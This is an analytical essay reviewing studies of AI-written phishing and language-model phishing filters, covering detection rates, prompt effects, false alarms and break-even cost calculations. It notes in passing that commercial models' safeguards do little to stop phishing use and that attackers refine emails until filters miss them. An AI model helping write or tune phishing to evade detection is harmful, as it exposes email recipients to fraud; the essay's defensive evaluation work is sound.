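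The authors became more positive about detection after a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did much better. But their complaint in the IEEE Access paper was that models were inconsistent, and they never reported whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same email the same score twice.

The 2026 recommendation is based on no new detection tests, only the same 381 emails and two models as the preprint, plus a calculation of what screening would cost at 2025 prices. It doesn't contradict the earlier warning, since a filter can be worth having even if attackers gain more from the same technology, as the authors still expect in the near term. But "ready" is a stronger word than the tests support. In the same paper, the authors leave testing detectors in real mail filters and against attackers who try to evade them to future work. They also write in the conclusion that effective AI defences are "technically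 feasible", which fits their results much better.

### Why attackers may gain more at first

Heiding and colleagues give four reasons attackers may benefit sooner than defenders. AI can make a large phishing campaign up to 50 times as profitable. Organisations need infrastructure, new policies and their users' trust before they can deploy AI detection, and attackers need none of these. The safeguards in commercial models do little to stop people from using them for phishing. Attackers can also test and refine their emails quickly and on a large scale.

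The 50-fold figure compares attackers who use AI with those who don't, when their targets have no AI filter. In the middle scenario of the team's model, 2.35% of clicks earn the attacker $136 each, and a fully automated attacker makes a profit of about $98 an hour. If a filter stopped 97.25% of the emails, the detection rate the team measured, revenue would fall from about $103 an hour to under $3. An hour of phishing costs about $5.25, including the wage the attacker could have earned elsewhere, so the attacker would be better off with an ordinary job. Even in the scenario most favourable to the attacker, the hourly profit would fall from $342 to about $4. The attackers' advantage therefore depends heavily on how many targets have a working filter and whether it keeps working once attackers adapt.

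Some obstacles to deployment are bigger than others. A company that gets its email from a large provider doesn't have to build its own filter, and Gmail and Outlook already offer features that use language models to summarise threads and flag suspicious messages. Privacy may be a bigger problem. Eilertsen and colleagues warn that sending all of an organisation's mail to a commercial model could be too expensive and could conflict with good privacy practice. They also tested Phi-4, a smaller model that can keep the mail in-house, on a high-end consumer desktop. It classified 90% of their 100 test emails correctly, compared with 96% and 97% for two commercial models.

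Weak safeguards make phishing emails easier to produce but don't make them harder to detect. Attackers can also test an email and keep changing it until it gets through, which is a more serious problem for a filter. Heiding's team did not test how well Claude detects emails refined this way.

### Filters and training for each person

The team also proposes fitting the defence to the individual. In the 2023 experiment, participants gave contradictory reasons for trusting or distrusting the emails. A free gift card, for example, attracted some and made others suspicious. In the IEEE Access paper, Heiding and colleagues conclude that a single approach for everyone is ineffective and suggest a language model could choose what to teach each person and how. The lesson might be a few sentences about the kind of email that had fooled that person.

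In the later papers, they extend the idea to filters. Their AI tool builds a profile of each target from public information, and they argue that defenders could use the same profiles. A spam filter could adapt to a user's cognitive biases and advise the user how to respond to a persuasive email. The profile could also show the user which public information helps attackers but is of no use to the user, so the user could remove it.

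The team has not tested any of this. Its tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants, but knowing someone's research projects doesn't mean knowing which kinds of persuasion work on them. Each participant also saw only one type of phishing email. To find out whether someone is especially vulnerable to appeals to authority, for example, the team would have had to send that person several emails of different kinds and look for a pattern.

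There is good reason to look for alternatives to ordinary training, though. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks on phishing links. Heiding and colleagues blame this partly on a lack of personalisation. They may be right, but the failure of general training doesn't show that personalised training would work. An employer would also have to protect the profiles, since a list of each employee's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

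The advice about public information is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a theory of anyone's psychology, and removing an old web page that nobody needs takes very little effort.

### What newer tests found

Other researchers have since tested more models, with a much larger share of legitimate mail, and most detection rates are high. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) tested GPT-4 on five collections of emails. GPT-4 caught 95.8% of the phishing, and 96.5% of the emails it flagged were phishing.

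GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing in Heiding's larger test, but in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) it classified 95% of a balanced set correctly, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (94%) and Grok-3 (88%). Both the emails and the prompts differed from Heiding's, so it's hard to tell what caused the gap. But someone who had read only the 2026 paper would have ruled out a model that works well on other mail. A high score can mislead in the same way, which is a reason not to trust Claude's 97.25% too much.

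Changing the prompt alone can greatly affect how much phishing a model catches. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Ron Litvak, an independent researcher, tested 11 models with 10 different system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them legitimate. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when told to prioritize security and 97% when told to prioritize efficiency. The same instruction raised one model's false-positive rate by 2.6 percentage points and another's by 65, which is further reason to doubt Heiding's general claim that priming a model for suspicion doesn't increase false positives.

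#### False alarms

Litvak's best prompts detected 93.7% of phishing emails, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. At those rates, in 10,000 emails of which 1% are phishing, they would catch about 94 phishing emails and raise about 376 false alarms, so only one warning in five would be right. When Litvak penalised high false-positive rates, only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and prompt remained attractive for deployment.

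The false-alarm rate on real mail may be even higher than 3.8%. In 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, the link led to the sender's own domain, so a model told to check this could easily clear them. Real companies often link to outside services for meetings or shared documents, and false alarms rose sharply on such emails.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* includes a test in which phishing made up 10% of the mail, closer to an ordinary inbox than an even split would be. The best F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. If detection rate and precision were both 0.86, about one in seven flagged emails would be legitimate. With phishing at 1% of the mail, nearly two in three of the same detector's warnings would be false.

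False alarms were also common in a test of newer models. *JEV vs. LLMs*, from November 2026, compares Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick with Jev 1.13, a model that returns a decision and a confidence value instead of writing text. Jev, which had the best results, caught 98% of the 740 phishing emails, but judging by its scores, it also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones, or 38%.

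That test was unusually hard because none of the four systems could read the body of the email. They received the sender's address, the subject line and a few facts about the email, such as its length, the number of spelling errors and whether it had a link. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that can read the whole message.

Tests on phishing websites show false-positive rates closer to Litvak's. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a GPT model caught 93.86% of the phishing sites and wrongly flagged 2.88% of the harmless ones. It was also uncertain about 22% of the harmless sites, which a working filter would still have to handle.

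#### Reworded emails and attackers who adapt

Simple rewording has a fairly modest effect. Ganiuly and Smaiyl replaced words with synonyms, changed the punctuation and asked the models to classify the emails again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for 91% of the emails overall and for 84% of the most heavily reworded ones. Even when the meaning score indicated no change, it gave the same verdict only 93% of the time, so heavy rewording doesn't explain every changed verdict. The inconsistency that worried Heiding's team in 2023 was smaller in this test but still present.

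These edits were automatic and weren't chosen to fool the model. Litvak found a much larger effect, with detection falling by up to half, when phishing emails passed the check that the prompt told the models to rely on. In nearly all the explanations Litvak analysed for the missed emails, the models had followed their instructions, but the instructions assumed something that was no longer true.

Some models that already did well with general safety instructions got worse when Litvak told them to look for particular signs. Their detection rates fell by up to 19 percentage points, apparently because they stopped weighing the rest of the email. Litvak argues that better prompts probably won't be enough and that models need outside information, such as threat-intelligence feeds, to check an email against. Ordinary filters already use such information, which is a good reason to add a language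 model to them instead of replacing them.

### When does screening pay for itself?

Heiding and colleagues also support their case for deployment with a cost calculation. Screening pays when the loss it prevents is greater than what it costs:

base rate × detection rate × expected loss per phishing email > cost of screening one email

The expected loss is the amount lost in a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that the recipient clicks and by the conversion rate (the chance that a click leads to a loss). The team sets the amount at $136 and borrows conversion rates from marketing, with 0.6% as the low estimate and 7.9% as the high one.

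For three models, the paper gives the break-even base rate, which is the smallest share of phishing in the mail at which screening would pay for itself. The table shows the results for the low conversion rate. The last column gives the recomputed detection rate that each result requires.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 emails | Published break-even base rate | Detection rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
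| GPT-5 | $3.36 | 0.69% | about 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $4.17 | 2.56% | about 20% |
| Claude Opus | $8.94 | 1.12% | about 97.6% |

For Claude Opus, $136 times 0.6% is about 82 cents. Multiplying this by a detection rate of 97.6% gives a saving of about 80 cents per phishing email. Screening costs 0.894 cents per email, which is 1.12% of 80 cents. This matches the published figure, but the calculation leaves out the chance that the recipient clicks, so it works only if people click on every phishing email.

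The detection rates are also doubtful, because the team didn't test any of these three models. The 97.6% matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average when each category of phishing counts equally. The 20% can't come from the 381-email test, which didn't include Gemini, but it would match 3 of the 15 phishing emails in the smaller 2024 test. The 60% would likewise match 9 of 15, but GPT-4o detected only 26% on the larger set. Using 26% would raise GPT-5's break-even rate from 0.69% to 1.56%. GPT-5 may well detect more phishing than GPT-4o did, but the team didn't measure this.

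Adding the click-through rates from the team's own experiment changes the result for Claude Opus considerably:

| Share of phishing emails clicked | Break-even base rate, 0.6% conversion | Break-even base rate, 7.9% conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as the published figures require | 1.12% | about 0.08% |
| 54%, as for the AI-written emails | 2.1% | 0.16% |
| 11.5%, as for the control emails | 9.8% | 0.74% |

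If about 1% of all emails are phishing, Claude Opus would lose money in every row at the low conversion rate and save money in every row at the high one. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether the conversion rate is taken from estate agents or from food and drink companies, and nobody knows which is closer to phishing.

In the main text, Heiding and colleagues write that most language models are probably already worth their cost as a defence. In the appendix, they say only that this may be true in some circumstances, and the numbers support only this weaker claim.

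The calculation also leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. The $136 is what an attacker gains, and a company may lose much more when it has to investigate a break-in and reset accounts. If the loss were ten times as large, the break-even base rate would be a tenth as high. But ordinary filters already stop some phishing, so the benefit of a language model should include only the phishing it catches that they would have missed.

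The most important omission is the cost of false alarms. If 1% of emails are phishing and a model wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, it would raise about ten false alarms per 1,000 emails. If an employee spends one minute checking each, at the US wage of $34.55 an hour that the team uses elsewhere, the false alarms would cost about $5.70. In the bottom right cell of the table, Claude Opus saves about $3 more than it costs per 1,000 emails, so including false alarms would turn that gain into a loss of about $2.60.

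Screening itself can now be much cheaper. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Jev processed 1,000 emails for about 1.5 cents, roughly 1/600 of what Heiding calculated for Claude Opus. But at Jev's false-positive rate of 38%, spending one minute checking each false alarm would cost about $217 per 1,000 emails.
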